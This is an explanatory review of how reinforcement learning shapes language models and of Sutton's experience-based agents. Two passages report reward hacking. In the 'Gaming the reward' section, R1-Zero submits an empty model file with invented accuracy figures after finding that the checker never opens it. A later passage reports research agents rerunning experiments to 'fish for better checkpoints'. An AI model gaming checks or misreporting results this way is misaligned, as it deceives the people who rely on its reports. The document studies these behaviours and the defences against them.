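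Guo and colleagues present this as the model discovering reflection for itself. But DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases like "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any RL, when Liu and colleagues gave it 500 mathematics questions. RL made such passages more common, but answers that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate. The length bias in GRPO may also explain some of the growth in response length. Researchers also dispute whether RL gave the model new abilities or only made existing ones more reliable.

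R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak outside the tasks it had trained on, following the instructions in one standard test only 46.6% of the time. DeepSeek first trained the second model, R1, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which people and another model had rewritten from R1-Zero's solutions. After more RL and training on about 800,000 further examples, R1 scored 83.3% on the instruction test and 79.8% on AIME.

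Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also found readability problems when they applied the R1-Zero approach to a trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero*. One of their remedies was to pick the shortest correct answer to each question, cut its redundant parts, and retrain the original model on the results.

### The human data underneath

R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, but R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to read that much. Guo and colleagues say this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

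People supplied much of the RL data too. It included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, each with a reference answer, and 17,000 programming problems. The questions ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, a range of difficulty that people had spent decades developing. R1-Zero is therefore evidence that RL can work without human demonstrations of how to solve the training questions, but not that it can work without human knowledge.

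### What this training leaves out

Compared with the Bayes-optimal objective, training of this kind simplifies the problem a great deal:

- Each episode consists of one question and one answer. The answer may run to tens of thousands of tokens, but nothing outside the model responds until it is finished.
- The only reward comes at the end, so the agent gets no direct information about which steps helped.
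- The objective contains no belief state, so it gives no explicit value to finding out which world the agent is in.
- Learning stops at release, although the model can still use what it reads in a conversation.

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent without a belief state can earn less reward than one that has it. Suppose four answers are equally likely to be right. A policy that settles on one of them in advance earns an average reward of 1/4. A Bayes-adaptive agent that sees the result of each attempt can rule out wrong answers until it reaches the right one, so it always earns 1.

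This example relies on feedback during the task, which a released model often lacks. A language model can also change its approach partway through an answer, because its state includes everything it has written so far. But the usual objective doesn't require it to learn this, since a policy that memorised the training answers would earn the full reward. Zhang and colleagues designed a training method that weighs several candidate answers and shifts between them as evidence comes in. It beat GRPO on several mathematics tests while using up to 50% fewer tokens.

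### Gaming the reward

A reward only approximates what the designer wants, and a model can learn to earn it without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Guo and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on a learned helpfulness score. The score kept rising while the model's results on programming contests got worse. They therefore used no learned reward models for R1-Zero, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final RL stage.

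Models can also game automated checks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that they could solve honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine learning model. It read the script that would check its work, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

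R1-Zero took such shortcuts in 13.9% of cases (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%). DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same pretrained model but relied mainly on imitation in its later training, did so in 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%). The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because DeepSeek-V3 also had some RL and R1-Zero had none of the usual training to make a model helpful and harmless. Two Anthropic models that had both RL and this kind of training took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, but did in 1.2% and 1.8% of cases on harder versions.

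Thaman also tested simple defences, such as hiding files that the model didn't need and checking each step separately. Across all the models, these reduced the rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

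## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model (2025 to 2026)

The sharp rise in R1-Zero's AIME score during reinforcement learning has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to solve problems it could never solve before, or the pretrained model may already have solved most of the test problems occasionally, and RL only made those successes frequent. In the second case, what a model learns from human data would limit what RL can achieve.

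### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models hundreds of attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts is

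$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

They compared base models (LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions that other groups had trained by RL on mathematics. They tested both on six sets of math problems, from school exercises to competition questions. They made similar comparisons for programming and questions about images, where the starting models already had some training in following instructions.

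The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version within 128 attempts. When Yue and colleagues ran RL themselves, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell as training went on.

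A test with just two problems shows how both can happen at once:

| Model | Chance per attempt, first problem | Chance per attempt, second problem | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| RL-trained | 90% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The RL-trained model is far better on one attempt, but it can no longer solve the second problem. The base model overtakes it at the 35th attempt. The RL-trained model therefore suits someone who needs one reliable answer, while the base model suits someone who can check answers automatically and run hundreds of attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and search help most on problems a model rarely solves, so losing the ability to solve them makes a model less useful for search.

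A model can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school problems, the base model answered 25 questions correctly at least once but in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of those questions, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

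The base models could still have learned more. In another test by Yue and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. By contrast, six RL algorithms performed about equally, each leaving the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods make a model more reliable at what it can already do, without giving it fundamentally new ways to reason. They left open whether much longer training would change this.

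### Rare abilities and new ones

A limited number of attempts can't show whether a model lacks an ability or just uses it very rarely. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is 2.5%. If RL raises the success rate to 1%, that chance becomes 92%. The problem then looks newly solvable, although the base model could already solve it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating pass rates over many attempts as a perfect measure of the reasoning a base model can produce.

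The question becomes trivial if attempts are unlimited, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability and so can in principle already produce any proof. AlphaGo Zero's first network could likewise have played any of the later program's games by chance, but nobody would say that it already knew how to play Go. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the problem and limit their claim to a practical number of attempts, up to about a thousand. By that definition, RL creates an ability if it raises a success rate from one in a billion to one in ten.

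RL can teach a model to solve problems it almost never solves at first, if the model can learn in stages. Suppose a solution needs three separate tricks, each of which the model uses 1% of the time. It uses all three together about once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone gives it almost nothing to learn from. If training on easier problems rewards the tricks one at a time and raises each to 50%, the model solves the hard problem once in eight attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes training on a graded series of problems to get past the base model's limits.

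### Where coverage grows

Longer training also produced evidence against the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, a method they called ProRL. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the training took 16,000 GPU-hours and uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. (A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the processors that run neural networks.)

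*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model hadn't solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving a growing number of others, so the overall score didn't show the gain. Luck might explain part of this gain, because a problem with a 0.2% success rate goes unsolved in 256 attempts 60% of the time, and the base model might solve it in a second batch. Luck is a harder explanation to apply to a further experiment, in which training used only updates from the hardest group of problems and pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

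In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the same RL training could raise or lower pass@1024, depending on the test. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. On most tests, especially in mathematics, RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, which is the usual pattern. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the Qwen base model rarely solved, RL raised that model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the Qwen model's change in pass@1024 on one programming test.

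They then compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after training, with 16 answers from each stage for each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers from after training used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 answers from before training compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the later ones used binary search, which repeatedly halves the list being searched. This doesn't prove that RL invented the strategy, because a strategy that a model uses 5% of the time is missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

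Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which RL changes only how often a language model uses each of its existing strategies. Suppose a language model uses algebra 90% of the time and exhaustive search 10%, and algebra solves more of the training problems. RL then drives the use of search towards zero, and test problems that only search can solve become unsolvable in practice. If search solves more of the training problems, RL makes it common, and problems the model rarely solved become easy. Pass@1024 can therefore rise or fall without the model learning any new strategy.

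### Forgetting easy problems

Forgetting may explain why earlier studies disagreed. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in a small image classifier whose training they fully controlled. They first trained it on data in which some classes were much more common than others, then used RL with a reward of 1 for each correct label. RL on the common classes reduced pass@k. RL on the rare classes raised it at first, but it then fell as the classifier forgot the common ones. A classifier that started from random weights had no such decline.

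Larger language models behaved similarly. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed easy and hard problems, RL mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on the hard problems did more to extend what the model could solve, but long training on them made it forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting can outweigh the gain in mathematics, which pretraining covers well, whereas the gain is visible on an unfamiliar task because the model has little to forget.

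RL may also leave most of a model's internal workings unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues could often approximate an RL-trained model well with a linear adjustment to the pretrained one, and they found that its internal features had hardly changed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that RL changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in RL and a clear one by the end. These findings are compatible, since a network can gain a few features while most of it stays the same.

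The evidence therefore suggests that the results of RL depend strongly on the base model's abilities, though it doesn't show that those abilities set a fixed ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this dependence in chess, where researchers can control everything a model has seen. How well a model predicted its pretraining data could be used to predict its strength after a given amount of RL. Models that had seen more pretraining data also gained reward faster during RL.

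### At most one bit per answer

LeCun's objection that a reward carries little information also applies when a program marks a language model's answers right or wrong. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the result, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$. At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits because it is rare, and a failure carries about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt. The average is the same at a success rate of 99%, so the model learns as little from problems that are too easy as from problems that are too hard.

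In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information a model gets from RL and from pretraining. Each token of text provides up to 16 bits at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. In RL, a reasoning model may have to write 10,000 tokens to get a single bit, and an agent working on a long task may need a million. Ord concluded that RL yields between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computing.

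R1-Zero's published figures give a similar result. Each of its 5.3 million training answers was marked right or wrong, which supplied at most one bit per answer, or about 660 kilobytes in total. At 3 bits a token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of its pretraining supplied about 5.5 terabytes, over eight million times as much. Khatri and colleagues put the RL at 3.75% of pretraining's compute, so for the same amount of compute, RL supplied at most about 1/300,000 as much information. The actual gap may be larger, since generating text uses hardware less efficiently than reading it, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out.

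But R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose fivefold. One explanation is that selecting an approach takes much less information than describing it. If the model already knows a thousand ways to approach a problem, picking one takes only 10 bits. This fits the view that RL mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. A mathematics question also determines its answer, so computation can make up for a sparse reward, as it did for AlphaGo Zero.

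Ord also cautions that his figures are upper limits, because a model may not learn everything a signal contains, and that rewards for partial success can carry more than one bit. He adds that much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, whereas knowing whether an answer was right is nearly always relevant. Ord suspects that the low information rate will make RL narrow, with large gains on the tasks developers train for and few elsewhere. The results of Cheng and colleagues partly support him. Training on mathematics improved some other skills and damaged others, and on many tests the same data moved the scores of the Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions.

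Andrej Karpathy is also critical of RL, although he thinks the alternatives are much worse. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that the field's focus on games in the 2010s was a misstep. His project in OpenAI's early years tried to train agents to use websites with a mouse and keyboard, but an agent that clicks at random almost never earns a reward. Agents that use websites now work because developers start from a language model. Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the process that gave animals their inborn abilities. He also doubts that people use RL for much besides motor skills, though he gave no experimental evidence for this intuition. His point about the starting model agrees with the results on coverage.

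### What more computing buys

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated the returns to RL from OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to answer questions, its AIME score rose from about 20% to 80%. A 100-fold increase in RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much RL.

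This was practical while RL used a tiny share of the total computing. If RL takes 1% as much computing as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% to the total. Once RL takes as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord estimated that matching the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL computing, which he considered infeasible.

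Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord had read slopes off a few points on charts whose computing axes had no numbers. Better algorithms can also make the slope steeper. The reply accepts that most gains from RL come with longer and more expensive answers, but argues that RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, however much computing was used to run them. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year.

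Khatri and colleagues had more direct evidence, from experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that accuracy on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the computing spent on RL, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing that gives half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if $R_0 = 0.25$, $A = 0.61$ and $B = 2$, accuracy is 0.43 at $C_{\text{mid}}$. Ten times as much computing raises it to 0.606, and another tenfold increase adds less than 0.004.

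A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. The curve's ceiling depends on the model and the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other changes to the method affected only how fast the model approached its ceiling.

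Predictions are less reliable outside the training subject. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their runs, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Results in mathematics stayed close to the predictions, while those in programming and planning varied more. One run kept improving in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and the other levelled off. The two patterns were almost indistinguishable over the fitted range, so logarithmic improvement is weak evidence that a ceiling is far away.

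### Proofs that no one had found

In autumn 2026, the performance of AI systems rose well beyond human level in parts of mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

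Other proofs came within weeks. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In late November both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. In the post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow called this the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. Unlike AIME questions, these problems had no known solutions for a model to memorise during pretraining.

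Human-level intelligence, judged by performance, also requires breadth, and results there were more mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work as they would a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In an earlier, smaller trial, AI had failed every task.

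### How much of this came from RL

Developers publish little that shows how much reinforcement learning (RL) adds to a pretrained model. DeepSeek disclosed the processor time used for R1-Zero's RL. OpenAI indicated that o3 used more than ten times as much computing for RL as o1, but left the amounts off its charts. xAI showed Grok 4 using roughly as much computing for RL as for pretraining. Meta reported that the training scores of its model Muse Spark rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Most of these figures describe how much RL a model received, and none measures how much RL contributed to a particular result.

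There is some evidence that RL contributed a lot in mathematics and programming. In a comment quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Karpathy attributed the rapid progress in programming to rewards that a program can check, and to the commercial value of the work, which attracts most of the developers' effort. Lean provides the same kind of reward for proofs. But pretraining also improved, and models now use far more computing on each problem. Epoch AI notes that models have also become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that RL doesn't seem to be driving this. To isolate RL's share in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone would have to give the same pretrained model, without RL, the same guidance, computing and proof checker.

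### Learning something new

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring whether an agent can learn as well as people do. Its small games come without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score takes into account how many actions people need. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reported at the benchmark's launch in March that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to results Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup.

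This is a very large change in eight months, and it undermines the claim that such models can't learn an unfamiliar game from a little play. The gap between 70.3% and 100% also shows how much the software around a model can matter. However, we can't tell from the scores how much the models practiced on similar games during training. Each game is also short, so success doesn't show that a model can keep improving over weeks of work. In July 2026, before the November models came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience on EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game.

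Research takes longer still, and the learner has to find ideas that nobody has given it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen this method. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% once Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. It also seemed to rely on techniques that Sol already knew.

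Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. This is reward hacking in a research setting, and because of it Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves.

The test sets a high standard because it compares each model with a successful published method rather than with what a typical researcher would find on the same budget. But a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle, since two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data and still didn't match its result. Astra got the highest score with an entry based on a partial reconstruction of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments.

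## Agents meant to learn from experience alone (2024 to 2026)

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so anything it discovers during a task is lost unless someone saves it as text. Richard Sutton thinks such models therefore lack real intelligence. *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮* (黄, 2026) reports that, at Tsinghua University on 3 December 2026, he called them "learned machines" rather than learning machines.

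Sutton had set out his criticism in Shanghai in July. According to *强化学习之父* (金, 2026), he complained that language models have no goal, because they learn to behave like people without a reward that indicates whether the behaviour was good. He also said that developers have used up many sources of high-quality human data, and that training on such data can't produce new knowledge.

The first complaint describes pretraining better than current models, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model a goal, although the rewards usually stop when training ends. The second is hard to reconcile with the new mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, but the models that produced them had learned from rewards as well as from human data.

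Sutton's alternative is an agent that starts with no knowledge of its particular world and learns for as long as it runs, using only its own actions, observations and rewards.

### A world larger than the agent

In 2024 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed published the main argument for this programme, the big world hypothesis. Javed had presented it in a 2023 talk, which Amii's *ai seminar series 2023 khurram javed* summarises. He argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the optimal policy or value function even with unlimited data. This limit on what the agent can store is separate from the difficulty of finding an optimum, which the hardness theorems address.

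An agent this limited may do better if it never stops learning. Suppose it walks back and forth between a black room and a white room, spends 20 steps in each, and has to predict the next colour it will see. It can store only one number, its prediction, where 0 means black and 1 means white. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If the agent instead changes its prediction to the latest colour after every step, it is wrong only on the first step of each visit, and its average error is 0.05. The shrinking step sizes that guarantee convergence for Q-learning would leave its prediction near 0.5. Continual learning thus reduces the error by a factor of five, even though the rooms never change. Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver made this point with a similar example in 2007.

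Making the agent bigger doesn't remove the problem if it is part of its world. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the agent as a program running inside the computer that simulates everything else. It proves that such an agent, whatever its capacity, faces the equivalent of a POMDP with infinitely many states.

However, the hypothesis doesn't show that an agent's weights have to change. If the agent in the two rooms can remember the last colour it saw, the fixed rule "predict that colour again" does as well as learning. A language model can adapt in this way to the text in front of it, as long as that text fits in its context window. The argument is also hard to test. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, complain that the artificial environments researchers use for continual learning change in unnatural ways and don't capture how much larger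 the world is than the agent.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Continual learning is also difficult in practice because ordinary neural networks gradually become worse at learning new things, as Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. This loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier.

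Their first test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In each task, the network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 images, was tested on 200 others, and moved on to a new pair. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Its accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some step sizes it did worse.

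In a second test, an 18-layer network started with five classes of image and received five more at a time until it had 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The problem was worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm behind OpenAI Five, while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. An RL agent's data changes even in a constant environment, because its experience changes whenever its behaviour does.

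Many units in the networks had stopped responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If that sum is negative for every input to the network, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect its output, so gradient descent can't revive it.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces such units while training continues. After each update it revises a usefulness score $u$ for every unit:

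$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights that add up to 4 in absolute value has a score of 2, and a unit that always outputs zero has a score of zero. Periodically, the algorithm takes the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already computes. The new unit therefore starts with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a fixed number of updates. In the 100-class test, the last layer had 512 units and the algorithm replaced one of them about every 200 updates.

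That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the 100-class test. PPO with continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights also kept improving when friction was constant. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning needs a source of randomness as well as gradient descent. Their ImageNet results are weaker evidence for this, because a penalty on large weights, without added randomness, kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The 100-class test is stronger evidence, because the network already had such a penalty and still lost plasticity.

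The study covered fairly small networks. It took a thousand to ten thousand times as much computing as training one network, which made testing large language models impractical. It also provides little evidence about forgetting, because the network in the 100-class test kept training on the old classes. Sutton nevertheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He makes the claim in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, one of his investors.

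### Learning from each step once

Most deep RL agents don't learn from each step as it happens. DQN learns from stored frames, and GRPO updates only after a whole group of answers is finished. At Tsinghua, Kris De Asis, a student of Sutton's, compared this to a penguin whose wing is on fire while its algorithm happens to replay a happy memory of catching fish.

TD learning and Q-learning originally used each step of experience once, then discarded it. This usually failed with deep networks, a problem researchers call the stream barrier. One cause is that a single update can change an estimate far too much. Suppose the estimate is a weight times a feature, the feature is 10, and the step size is 0.1. If the estimate is too low by 1, the update adds 1 to the weight and therefore 10 to the estimate, leaving it too high by 9. A step size of 0.01 would have removed the error.

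*Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* introduced the stream-x algorithms, which overcome this barrier. They shrink steps that would overshoot and keep the network's inputs and internal signals on a steady scale. In Amii's *Rupam Mahmood, Streaming Deep RL, Upper Bound 2025* (2025), Rupam Mahmood said the algorithms require orders of magnitude less computation than batch methods.

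黄 writes that by December 2026 streaming agents had come close to batch methods on some video games and simulated robots. De Asis said that streaming had matched SAC, a standard actor–critic algorithm that reuses stored experience, with about 1/140 of the computation. Using each step only once saves computation but doesn't by itself reduce the number of steps an agent needs. De Asis described streaming as an extreme setting chosen for studying continual learning, and said that an agent could also keep some of its experience for later training.

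### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton made the broader case for learning from experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). They argued that human data had made AI far more general than AlphaZero, but that agents had lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They wrote that good human data is running out in important fields such as mathematics and science, while the data an agent gets from its own experience improves as the agent does.

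They expected four changes. Agents would learn from one long stream of experience, possibly lasting years, instead of short, separate conversations. Agents would act through sensors and machines as well as text. Their rewards would come from measured consequences rather than a person's opinion of a proposed action. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. Finally, agents would plan using predictions about the world, in whatever form of reasoning worked best.

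Their main example was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker. This is good evidence that experience can take an agent beyond its human data. But because AlphaProof also began with a network pretrained on human code and mathematics, it is no evidence that the agent could have done without that data.

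### OaK, step by step

Sutton's own design for such an agent is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches a door. Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the idea in 1999. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives Sutton's outline of how the agent would build up abstractions:

1. **Features.** The agent constructs new features of its situation from its observations and existing features. One might indicate that it is standing at a door.
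2. **Subtasks.** It sets itself the task of making a feature occur, while still taking account of ordinary reward along the way.
3. **Options.** It learns a policy for the subtask by RL.
4. **Models.** It learns to predict where each option ends and how much reward it collects before then.
5. **Planning.** It uses these models to choose among options, and the results suggest which features are worth having.

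All five steps run continually. Each weight in the agent also has its own step size, which the agent learns. The step size should grow when successive corrections to the weight point the same way and shrink when they cancel out.

Planning uses a version of Bellman's equation with options in place of actions:

$$V(s) = \max_o \Big[ R(s,o) + \sum_{s'} P_\gamma(s' \mid s,o)\, V(s') \Big]$$

$R(s,o)$ is the discounted reward collected while option $o$ runs. $P_\gamma(s' \mid s,o)$ is the probability that the option ends in state $s'$, discounted for the time the option takes.

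Planning with options can make the search much shorter. Suppose an agent has four actions and the coffee it wants is 60 steps away, so there are $4^{60}$, or about $10^{36}$, possible sequences of actions. If it instead has four options, and three of them in the right order lead to the coffee, it needs to compare only 64 sequences. This works only if the agent already has suitable options, so OaK moves much of the difficulty from planning to choosing features and subtasks.

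Infants seem to make that choice well. In an interview with 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton said that a baby sets itself small problems and moves to another when it stops learning. He suggested rewarding an agent for its own learning progress. Such a reward could avoid a weakness of novelty bonuses like Agent57's, which can keep rewarding an agent for watching random static because it is always new, even when the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

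In July 2026 Sutton said that the OaK design was complete in theory but that he couldn't yet implement it, and that general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. That account doesn't name the missing parts, but *Rich Sutton’s OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), a blog post on his talk of the previous year, lists two: reliable continual learning in deep networks, and a good way to generate new features. Both are central because OaK's first step is to generate features, and every later step has to keep learning without forgetting what it has learned.

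### Learned rules and learned worlds

Researchers have had some success using machine learning to find the learning algorithm itself. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind described one such method, DiscoRL, in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, October 2025). Each agent outputs a policy and extra predictions with no predefined meaning. A second network uses the agent's outputs and rewards to set targets for the agent to learn from. Training adjusts this network so that agents that learn from its targets earn more reward.

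The rule that DiscoRL found on 57 Atari games outscored every earlier rule on those games, with an interquartile mean of 13.86 times the human reference. It also beat MuZero and PPO on Procgen, whose games weren't used in the search. Rules found on a larger variety of environments worked better on new ones. This applies the advice of *The Bitter Lesson* to RL algorithms. The agents still started each game with random weights, though, and needed much more play than a person does.

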